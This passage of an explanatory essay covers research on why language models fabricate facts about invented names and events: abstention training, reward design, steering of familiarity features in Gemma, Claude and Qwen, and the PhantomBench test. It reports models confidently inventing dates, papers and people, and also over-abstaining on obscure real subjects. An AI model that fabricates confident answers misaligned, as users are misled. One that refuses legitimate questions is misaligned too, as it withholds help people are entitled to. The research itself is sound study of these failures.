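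*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related method that Meta used to train Llama 3, which it released to the public. The researchers took a passage from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times without the passage. Another copy of Llama 3 compared each answer with the passage and judged whether the answer was informative. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the researchers had Llama 3 write a refusal for that question and added it to the training data.

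This method needs no human-written questions, and it targets the most damaging replies, which are specific and wrong. It also shows that training on a fact doesn't ensure a model can recall it, since every question came from a passage in the pretraining text and the model still got some of them wrong on every attempt. One weakness is that Llama 3 graded its own answers. Having the passage to compare them with made grading much easier than answering, but any grading mistakes would have gone into the labels.

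### Why teaching new facts can backfire

When a model doesn't know the answer to a training question, a developer could supply the correct answer instead of "I don't know". The model would learn a true fact, but it would also learn to give specific answers about subjects on which it has nothing stored. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a 2023 lecture that this teaches a model to hallucinate.

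Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-M, a Google model, about many simple facts, such as where a person was born. They used several prompts for each fact and sorted the facts by how often the model was right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size, varying only the share of facts that the model had never got right.

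The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned them, their accuracy on other facts, including ones the original model had known, fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this loss because the copies had learned few of the unknown facts by then. The most useful training examples were facts that the original model got right only some of the time. Training only on facts it already knew well gave worse results.

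In another experiment, the researchers used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. They compared keeping the correct answers for those facts with replacing all those answers with "I don't know". The last two columns of the table can be derived from the first two.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Share of test questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
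|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The second model gave 40 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about 4 points fewer correct ones. If both models had stored roughly the same facts, the second could have correctly answered about one in ten of the questions it declined. The comparison makes abstention look slightly better than it should, because the first model was trained until the new facts did the most harm. With early stopping, the first model got 43.0% right.

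In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that as test questions became less familiar, a fine-tuned model's answers moved closer to the answers paired with the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model made up specific answers of the same kind if those examples had specific answers, and abstained if they had "I don't know". On this account, fine-tuning teaches a model a default reply for unfamiliar questions, and developers can choose that default.

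Later work points to a second mechanism. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up biographies, so they knew exactly which facts each model had read. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, it quickly began to lose what it had stored about the old ones. The models also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in their training data at about the same time as they started recalling facts about those who were.

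Damage to stored facts helps explain why Gekhman and colleagues' models got worse on things they had known. It matters less for an invented strike, because the model has no stored date for it. The model's default reply matters more in that case, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that "I don't know" could become the default for the Dock Hill question. But this requires the question to be unfamiliar to the model, and the words "miners' strike" are familiar.

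### Rewarding abstention

Supervised fine-tuning uses labels that developers collected before training, and some of those labels become inaccurate as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model keeps generating new replies, and developers reward each one according to its result.

The reward most often used for questions with checkable answers is binary: a correct answer gets a high reward, and anything else gets a low one. *TruthRL* (2025) compares this with a ternary reward, which has three values:

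> reward = +1 if the answer is correct, 0 if the model abstains, −1 if the answer is wrong

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the replies with one another. Each reply gets an advantage:

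> advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. The table shows the advantages for three hypothetical groups of eight replies. Each cell lists the values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, in that order.

| Replies in the group | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
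|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 2 abstain, 6 wrong | none, 0, 0 | none, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 2 abstain, 4 wrong | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 |
| 5 correct, 2 abstain, 1 wrong | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | +0.71, −0.71, −2.12 |

With the binary reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. On a question the model can't answer, all eight replies get the same reward and the model learns nothing. On any question where at least one reply is correct, training makes abstentions less likely. The model therefore gradually stops abstaining, even though the reward penalizes abstentions no more than wrong answers. Consistent with this, *TruthRL* reports that the binary reward quickly reduced abstentions to nearly zero, while the ternary reward kept them at a meaningful level.

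The ternary reward can encourage or discourage abstention. The group average is the number of correct replies minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. An abstention scores 0, which is above average when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and below average when the reverse is true. In the experiments, abstentions became rarer over training in groups that contained at least one correct answer and more common in groups where abstaining was the better choice. In the middle row of the table, abstention is still slightly encouraged despite two correct answers, so the decline in groups with a correct answer presumably came from questions that the models usually got right.

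Across four tests that require factual knowledge, *TruthRL* reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with the binary reward. Its truthfulness score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, rose by 21.1%. The gains held for models from different developers, both with and without retrieved documents. But the score weights correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers exactly as the ternary reward does, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage. The drop in hallucinations is stronger evidence of improvement, although a model can also achieve it by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

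Training can only reinforce replies that the model produces. If all eight replies to a question give a wrong date, they all get −1, every advantage is zero, and the rewards provide no signal for changing the model. This is a serious limitation on questions where the model is most confident in a false answer. Developers can get around this by first fine-tuning the model on some examples of abstention, so that it says "I don't know" often enough for the reward to have an effect.

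A ternary reward also can't express OpenAI's ranking of five outcomes, since it treats a hedged answer like a confident one. A developer could assign a value to each outcome, but the ranking gives only their order, and the model's best policy depends on the distances between them. Suppose the values are 1 for a confident right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a confident wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected rewards are:

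> confident answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
>
> hedged answer: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

The model should then abstain when p is below 50%, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer confidently above that. If the developer lowers the value of a hedged wrong answer from −0.5 to −1.5, hedging beats abstaining only above 75% and beats a confident answer only below 75%. The model would then have no reason to hedge, although the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

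### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach leaves the decision to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer along with a number for how confident they were in it. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is:

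> reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards a correct answer. The second is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It penalizes confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows the reward for three levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
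|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model does best by stating 30%. In general, if p is the real chance of being right, the expected reward works out as:

> expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model should always state its real chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer just because its chance of being right is easier to estimate.

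Other ways of scoring forecasts can reward a wrong answer more than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score, for example, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states 50% confidence. Adding the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness gives an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0. With the Brier score, an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward.

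Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several documents. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. After RLCR, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was within about a point of the ordinarily trained model's. On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

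Accuracy falls only slightly, partly because it is measured with the model still answering every question, so the model can't lose points by abstaining too often. That loss appears only when someone sets a minimum confidence for showing users an answer. But the developer can then raise the minimum for uses where mistakes do more harm, without retraining the model.

Ideally, a model trained this way would answer the Dock Hill question with a date and a confidence close to zero. The software around the model would then have to replace the date with "I don't know", because a user who saw both might remember the date and forget the number. Chat products don't usually show confidence scores. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked models not to express uncertainty in percentages unless a user or developer requested it, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be".

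### What companies disclose about their own training

Most of these experiments used small models and a few sets of questions. Companies disclose less about how they train the models that people use, though Meta's account of Llama 3 is unusually specific. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training, but this doesn't reveal which examples or rewards teach Claude to abstain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some of these tasks required a tool, such as web search, that OpenAI had switched off or made return errors. In such cases, earlier models had often made up the information they should have retrieved.

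To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. So training can greatly reduce confident answers about something that isn't there. However, a model can tell from the conversation that an image is missing. The Dock Hill question contains no clue that the strike never happened, so the model has to judge that from what it learned in training.

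### Whether the training carries over to invented things

The labels and rewards used in training usually come from questions with a known answer. Like SimpleQA, this training may therefore never require the model to consider whether the strike in a question took place. It can help with invented things only indirectly, if the model treats an invented strike like a real one whose date it doesn't know.

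Some evidence suggests that models trained to say "I don't know" can learn to decline questions about invented things. Zhang and colleagues tested their R-Tuning models on several sets of unanswerable questions, including some about made-up concepts and some with false premises. The trained models declined the large majority, while models without the training seldom did. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, asked models about scientific papers published after their training text ended. Those papers exist, but to a model they resemble invented ones because it can't have read either. Models trained to admit ignorance declined these questions far more often than they had before that training.

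These results are encouraging, but they may partly reflect the general reluctance to answer that Jung and Gonen's results suggested. To rule that out, researchers need to ask about real things that are just as obscure, because a model can easily recognise famous people and places.

Developers can also put unanswerable questions into the training data. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with mathematics problems they had altered to have no solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced abstentions by more than 80%. When altered problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to abstain and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions, which suggests that models can learn something more general than spotting faulty mathematics problems.

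Questions about invented events would be even easier to produce in bulk. A developer could use Jung and Gonen's method of recombining real names, and could label the resulting questions without sampling any answers. But a model will learn whatever distinguishes questions about invented events from questions about real ones in its training data. If the invented names sound odd, it may learn to decline questions that contain odd names. It would then still give a date for the invented Dock Hill strike, which sounds ordinary, and might refuse to discuss a real village with a strange name.

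The wording of the training answers also matters. Suppose a user asks about an invented miners' strike at Dock Hill. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know when the Dock Hill miners' strike began" avoids giving a false date but leaves the user believing that the strike happened. A better reply would be "I'm not aware of a miners' strike at Dock Hill". Developers need to teach this reply with examples in which the premise is false, because giving it to a question about a real strike could cast doubt on something true.

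Training on such examples can also make a model answer "I don't know" to questions about real events. A real strike that the pretraining text mentioned once, in a local newspaper, may be almost as unfamiliar to the model as one that never happened. If the model learns to answer "I don't know" about every strike it barely recognises, it will do so for some real ones too. This over-abstention will mainly affect questions about obscure people, places and events. A developer can avoid it only to the extent that the model's internal activity differs between a name that appeared a few times in the training text and one that never appeared.

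## The internal signal that separates familiar from unfamiliar names

In several models, internal activity differs between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't. The difference appears while the model reads the question, so it can affect a reply even when the model does no written reasoning or search. Two teams have studied it closely, one in Google's small Gemma 2 models and the other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Experiments from 2026 confirm that the signal exists, but suggest that it has less direct control over whether a model declines to answer than the first results implied.

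### Features and steering

For each token, every layer of Qwen3-4B produces a list of 2,560 numbers called activations. A single activation rarely represents a recognisable concept, because models represent more concepts than they have activations. Researchers therefore look for features. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across the whole list, such as raising the twelfth number slightly and lowering the fortieth a lot.

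One tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large collection of directions, using only a few of them for any one token:

> activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is that direction's strength on the token, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero. Researchers call a feature active when its strength is above zero, and they label it by reading passages where it is active. A label such as "unfamiliar name" is therefore an interpretation, and other researchers might read the same passages differently.

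A feature could be active on unfamiliar names and still have no influence on the reply. To find out, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running, and see whether the reply changes:

> new activations = activations + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative one weakens it.

### Finding the features in Gemma

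In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its answers with the database. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

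Next, they recorded which features were active on the last token of each name and gave each feature a separation score:

> score = share of known names on which the feature is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For example, a feature that is active on 70% of known films and 10% of unknown ones scores 60 points. To find features for unknown names, the researchers instead subtracted the known share from the unknown share. They wanted a feature that worked for all four types of name, so they picked the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers.

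The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", the film title "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". An invented title can therefore register as unfamiliar even if it closely resembles a real one, at least when the real one is very famous.

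The separation is far from perfect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two features in Gemma 2 2B on 800 names that had not been used to select them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature. This means the known-entity feature would correctly rank a random pair of one known and one unknown name about 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

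Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training text ended. The table shows how many titles activated each feature.

| Feature active on the title | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was rarely active on these songs, but the unknown-entity feature was also inactive on nearly half of them. Some of these inactive cases may not be failures, since the training text could have contained some of the titles, and a new song can share its title with an old one.

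Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features simply respond to how predictable a name's spelling is, since the next piece of a famous title is easier to guess. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' strength and the predictability of each token. This test is weaker than it looks, because the features were active on at most 2.6% of tokens (about 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B), and a feature that is nearly always zero can't correlate strongly with much across a whole text.

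### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

The researchers found the features in the base model, which has had only pretraining. They then tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and steered it from the last token of the name to the end of the user's message. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added amount about twice the size of the activations.

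Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain on nearly all the questions, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The researchers then edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it did make Gemma answer some questions differently. For example, Gemma normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented details about him when this feature was strengthened.

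A feature from the base model also affects the chat model, which suggests that post-training reuses a distinction the model has already learned. Training a model to say "I don't know" may then teach it to connect an existing signal of unfamiliarity to a new reply. This would help explain why a few examples of abstention can affect how the model answers questions that never appeared in training.

The effect of steering is uneven, though. Gemma didn't know the basketball player Leo Barnhorst, and the researchers asked where he was born while increasing α in steps:

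| α | Gemma's reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Couldn't find any information about him |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give his birthplace |

The unknown-entity feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they copy associations such as "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature reduced that attention even for known names, so it may make facts harder to recall as well as making the model more likely to abstain.

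Asking the model directly is less informative. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the known-entity feature did not reduce abstentions.

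### The default reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gemma's features show that models distinguish known names from unknown ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a similar distinction leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline to answer. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million features, then traced which features strengthened or weakened one another on a particular prompt. Because the replacement isn't exact, they tested their explanation by changing features in Claude itself.

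The first example is Michael Batkin, a name Claude doesn't recognise. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The same weights produced both replies, so the difference came from the chat formatting.

The researchers describe three steps:

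1. **The default is to decline.** Claude has a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch them on.
2. **An unfamiliar name strengthens the default.** The words "Michael Batkin", along with a general feature for first names, activate a group of unfamiliar-name features. These further strengthen the "can't answer" features.
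3. **A familiar name suppresses it.** When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate known-entity and known-answer features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The Batkin question asks for a sport, so other features still push Claude towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. If something had suppressed the "can't answer" features, Claude would probably have named a random sport.

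Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper, is a real researcher who has written other papers. When asked to name one, Claude replied that it couldn't do so confidently, without implying that he had written none. The known-answer features were inactive, as expected for an unfamiliar name.

Claude did worse with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the features that had suppressed the default for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Claude probably recognised his name, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and then guessed a plausible paper because it couldn't recall one of his.

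To test these explanations, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or weakened groups of features and checked whether Claude's replies changed as expected.

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
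| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a wrong paper | Greatly weaken known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the explanation. The Karpathy result matters most, because it shows that the model could have declined to answer if the recognition features had been weaker. The third result doesn't fit, because if unfamiliar-name features make the model more likely to decline, strengthening them should have made Claude less likely to answer about Jordan. His known-entity features may have been too strong to overcome, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

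The researchers also had to change features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish cases where it worked. The four names therefore show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it determines whether Claude abstains. Later Claude models may also work differently.

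### Whether the signal controls abstention in normal use

A feature may have little to do with the model's ordinary behaviour if it changes a reply only when made several times stronger than it ever is in practice. Adding that much to the activations can disturb computations that the feature normally doesn't affect. Che and Li tested this possibility on Ferrando and colleagues' features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

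Che and Li first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names. Abstentions rose from 33% to 79%, a large effect but smaller than the near-total abstention in the original experiment. Part of the difference comes from scoring. The original study counted replies that contained certain phrases as abstentions, a method that would have put the steered replies at 92%. Che and Li instead used a language model as a judge, which didn't count replies that went on to give an answer.

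They then set the unknown-entity feature to fixed strengths, on 400 new questions:

| Strength of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the strength that the original steering reaches | 49.0% |

Within the feature's usual range, the rate rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Even at the highest strength, it rose by only 12 points, probably because Che and Li changed the feature on just one token here instead of steering it through to the end of the message.

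Another experiment used pairs of similar questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Gemma abstained about 28 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's strength from the unknown-name question to the known-name question reproduced only 12% of that difference, and doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5%. With 148 pairs, neither effect was clearly above zero.

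Familiarity does affect Gemma's accuracy. Che and Li found that the model was right 11.2 percentage points more often when they asked about subjects by their common names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than by rare aliases such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the common name into the question with the rare alias recovered nearly the whole gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. This feature therefore didn't carry the useful information that was present at the name.

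Che and Li got better results with a broader measure, the average difference in activations between known and unknown names, which combines many features into one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Doing the reverse removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to affect abstention, but the two models use it differently and neither relies on a single mechanism.

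This means that steering results alone are weak evidence for how a model normally decides, but it does not refute Lindsey and colleagues' account, since they changed groups of features in a different model. Both of the original studies relied on very large changes.

A signal can also detect invented names very well but be of little use for controlling the reply. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with between one and nine billion parameters. On its test, fake and real entities were perfectly separable from the fifth layer onwards. But steering along the direction that separated them barely changed abstention and could make fabrication worse. The direction that did control abstention was nearly at right angles to the detection direction and detected fake entities poorly. The two can be partly combined, since turning the detection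 direction 15 degrees towards the control direction raised one measure of refusal from 13% to 60%.

Detection may be perfect that early in the network partly because the fake names looked or sounded unusual, which would let a model separate them without knowing which names were real. The gap between detection and control existed before the models had any instruction training, which suggests that post-training doesn't create it. Developers may have to teach a model to use a distinction it already makes internally.

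### A direction computed from real and fictional names

Itai and colleagues computed their abstention direction by averaging the difference between questions about real and fictional things over 64 pairs, rather than searching through features one at a time. To make each pair, they took a question someone had typed into a search engine and had a language model replace the real name with a fictional one of the same type.

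Changing only the name matters because a direction reflects any consistent difference between the two groups of questions. When the researchers took the fictional and real questions from separate collections, the groups also differed in topic and wording, and the resulting direction had less effect on abstention. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the change in abstention.

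The researchers tested the abstention direction on 128 new pairs. One fictional question asked when the Eco Tough-Guys, a made-up baseball team, last had a no-hitter. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it didn't recognise the team. When the researchers subtracted the direction at a middle layer, the model gave the date 15 June 2023. Its written reasoning also placed the team in a real-sounding league. The intervention therefore changed how the model treated the team's existence throughout the reply, rather than only removing an opening such as "I'm not aware of".

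Adding the direction made the model abstain more often on real questions as well as fictional ones. A developer who used it this way would get fewer fabrications but also more unnecessary abstentions. The results also cover only two small models and questions in English. A name that is common in English text may be much rarer in Arabic or Japanese text, so the same model's recognition of it could differ by language.

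Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, interprets such directions more narrowly. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the activations along any of three directions turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing its activations, also produced a refusal about a third of the time. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

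The two results can both hold, because the researchers used different models and found their directions in different ways. Itai and colleagues compared real and fictional names, while Kazei looked for directions linked to refusing. Kazei found one of the three by comparing questions the model declined with ones it got wrong, took another from a sparse autoencoder feature, and found the third by optimising it directly. Directions chosen this way may have more to do with declining than with recognising a name.

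### Larger models and practical uses

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* also found the recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with roughly ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an area under the curve of 0.81, close to the figures for Gemma, and was again near the middle of the network.

Using the signal to improve the model's replies was less successful. According to Che and Li, Vicentino found that steering the single feature didn't improve the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and that disabling several features together increased hallucination. It is easier to make a model fabricate more by adjusting a few features than to make it abstain on the right questions.

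Other results are more encouraging. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extract directions associated with making up facts about unknown names, and report that steering along them can change the model's behaviour with little disruption. But steering requires someone to monitor and adjust the model each time it runs. Yang, Qiu and colleagues avoid this in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* by training the benefit of steering into the model's weights. Either method can only be as good as the distinction it relies on, which is mostly about whether a name is familiar.

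### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can recognise a name but lack the fact the user wants. To find their features, Ferrando and colleagues labelled a basketball player as known if the model got two facts right, such as a birthplace and a team, even if it got the date of birth wrong. They then chose features that matched this label, which describes how much the model can recall about the player in general.

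In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify the fact. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the name are identical whether the rest of the sentence is about the director, the running time or the screenwriter. The recognition signal at the name therefore can't indicate whether the model knows the director in particular.

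Later activations can include this information, and Itai and colleagues measured theirs at the end of the question, after both the name and the requested fact. But their pairs compare real names with fictional ones, not easy and hard questions about the same real person. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the resulting direction to respond to a missing fact about someone real. Researchers have also taken a different approach from recognising names, training classifiers to predict from activations whether an answer will be right.

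Kazei's test shows how often this gap can matter. It included 296 questions about well-known and obscure facts from before the end of Qwen3-1.7B's training text. The model got 156 wrong and didn't abstain on any. Asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. It did abstain on 147 questions about later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. Kazei attributes these abstentions to the recent dates, not to any recognition that a fact was missing. This is one very small model, but we would expect this behaviour if familiar subjects such as the Academy Awards make a model willing to answer.

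The Dock Hill question would pose a similar difficulty if "miners' strike" were familiar enough to suppress the default reply. Ferrando and colleagues tested four types of name, none of them events, so their results don't show whether the phrase is familiar enough.

A developer could require stronger recognition before the model answers. That might have stopped Claude from naming the wrong paper, because its recognition features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. But it could also stop Claude from answering questions about Karpathy that it would get right, such as what field he works in. Claude evidently knew his field, since the paper it wrongly named was from that field.

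## Why invented names and events pass as familiar

Experiments on a model's activations usually cover a few kinds of name in one or two models. Researchers can test far more names and models by looking only at the answers. They invent plausible names in bulk, ask many models about them, and count how often the models treat them as real. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen did this with 62,411 invented names and 23 models. In their full results, most models treated an invented thing as real more often when the question wasn't about whether it exists.

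### Building names from real parts

The test contains 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Terms are concepts from medicine, science or law, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Entities are mostly named events, such as a festival, an election or a strike.

Jung and Gonen's software makes an invented term by replacing half the words in a real one. A replacement can be a real word from another term, which can produce a name like "hemophilia lymphoma", or a blend of two words, cut where a common prefix or suffix begins or ends. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

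Entities need a different method because their names tend to have a common part and a specific part. The software finds word sequences that recur within a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and joins them to rarer words from the same category to make names like "Battle for Wagner". In the "Dock Hill miners' strike", the common part is presumably "miners' strike".

This produced 109,573 candidates, some of which were bound to be real. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. They discarded the 31,001 candidates (28%) that had at least one exact match, 5,549 of which appeared more than 1,000 times. They then thinned out names that shared the same common part, which left 62,411.

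A name missing from Dolma can still belong to something real, because the collection stops in 2023 and an exact search misses other wordings of the same name. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of 2,260 names in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search flagged 4.6% as existing, and Dolma contained a reworded version of 6.9%, though some of the rewordings meant something else. Leaving out either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points, so real names among the invented ones can't explain the findings.

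The quality of the names is a bigger concern. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample on a five-point scale, with some rare real names mixed in. Invented terms did about as well as real ones. Invented entities included vague names like "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" and scored 2.6 for specificity, against 3.6 for real ones. They scored 3.7 for plausibility, against 4.3. The plausibility gap wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison included only 12 real entities and could easily have missed a true difference. These flaws could bias the results in either direction. A vague name may prompt a general answer that counts as a fabrication, while a garbled one may make the model less likely to treat it as real.

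### Questions and grading

Each name goes into four kinds of question:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | Is there anything called "X"? |
| Meaning | What does "X" refer to? |
| Date | When was "X" first introduced? |
| Place | Where did "X" take place? |

A sample of the terms also went into questions about the origin of the name, its uses and its relation to other concepts.

Grading is simpler than in most factual tests because there is no correct answer to compare with. A reply counts as a fabrication if it gives information about the thing as though it were real or, on the existence question, confirms that the thing exists. Replies that express doubt, ask for context or suggest a typing error count as abstentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies. On 120 replies that four people had also graded, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

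Six small open models answered questions about the full set, and the other 17 about samples of it. The tests did not use web search, which often helps with invented names.

### How often models went along

Averaged over the six core models, the fabrication rate was 16.2% for existence, 22.0% for dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for meaning. The rates differed greatly between models. Google's Gemma 3 12B fabricated in 73% of its replies, and Llama 3.1 8B in 7%.

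The table shows fabrication rates for a selection of models on a sample of 1,200 entities.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
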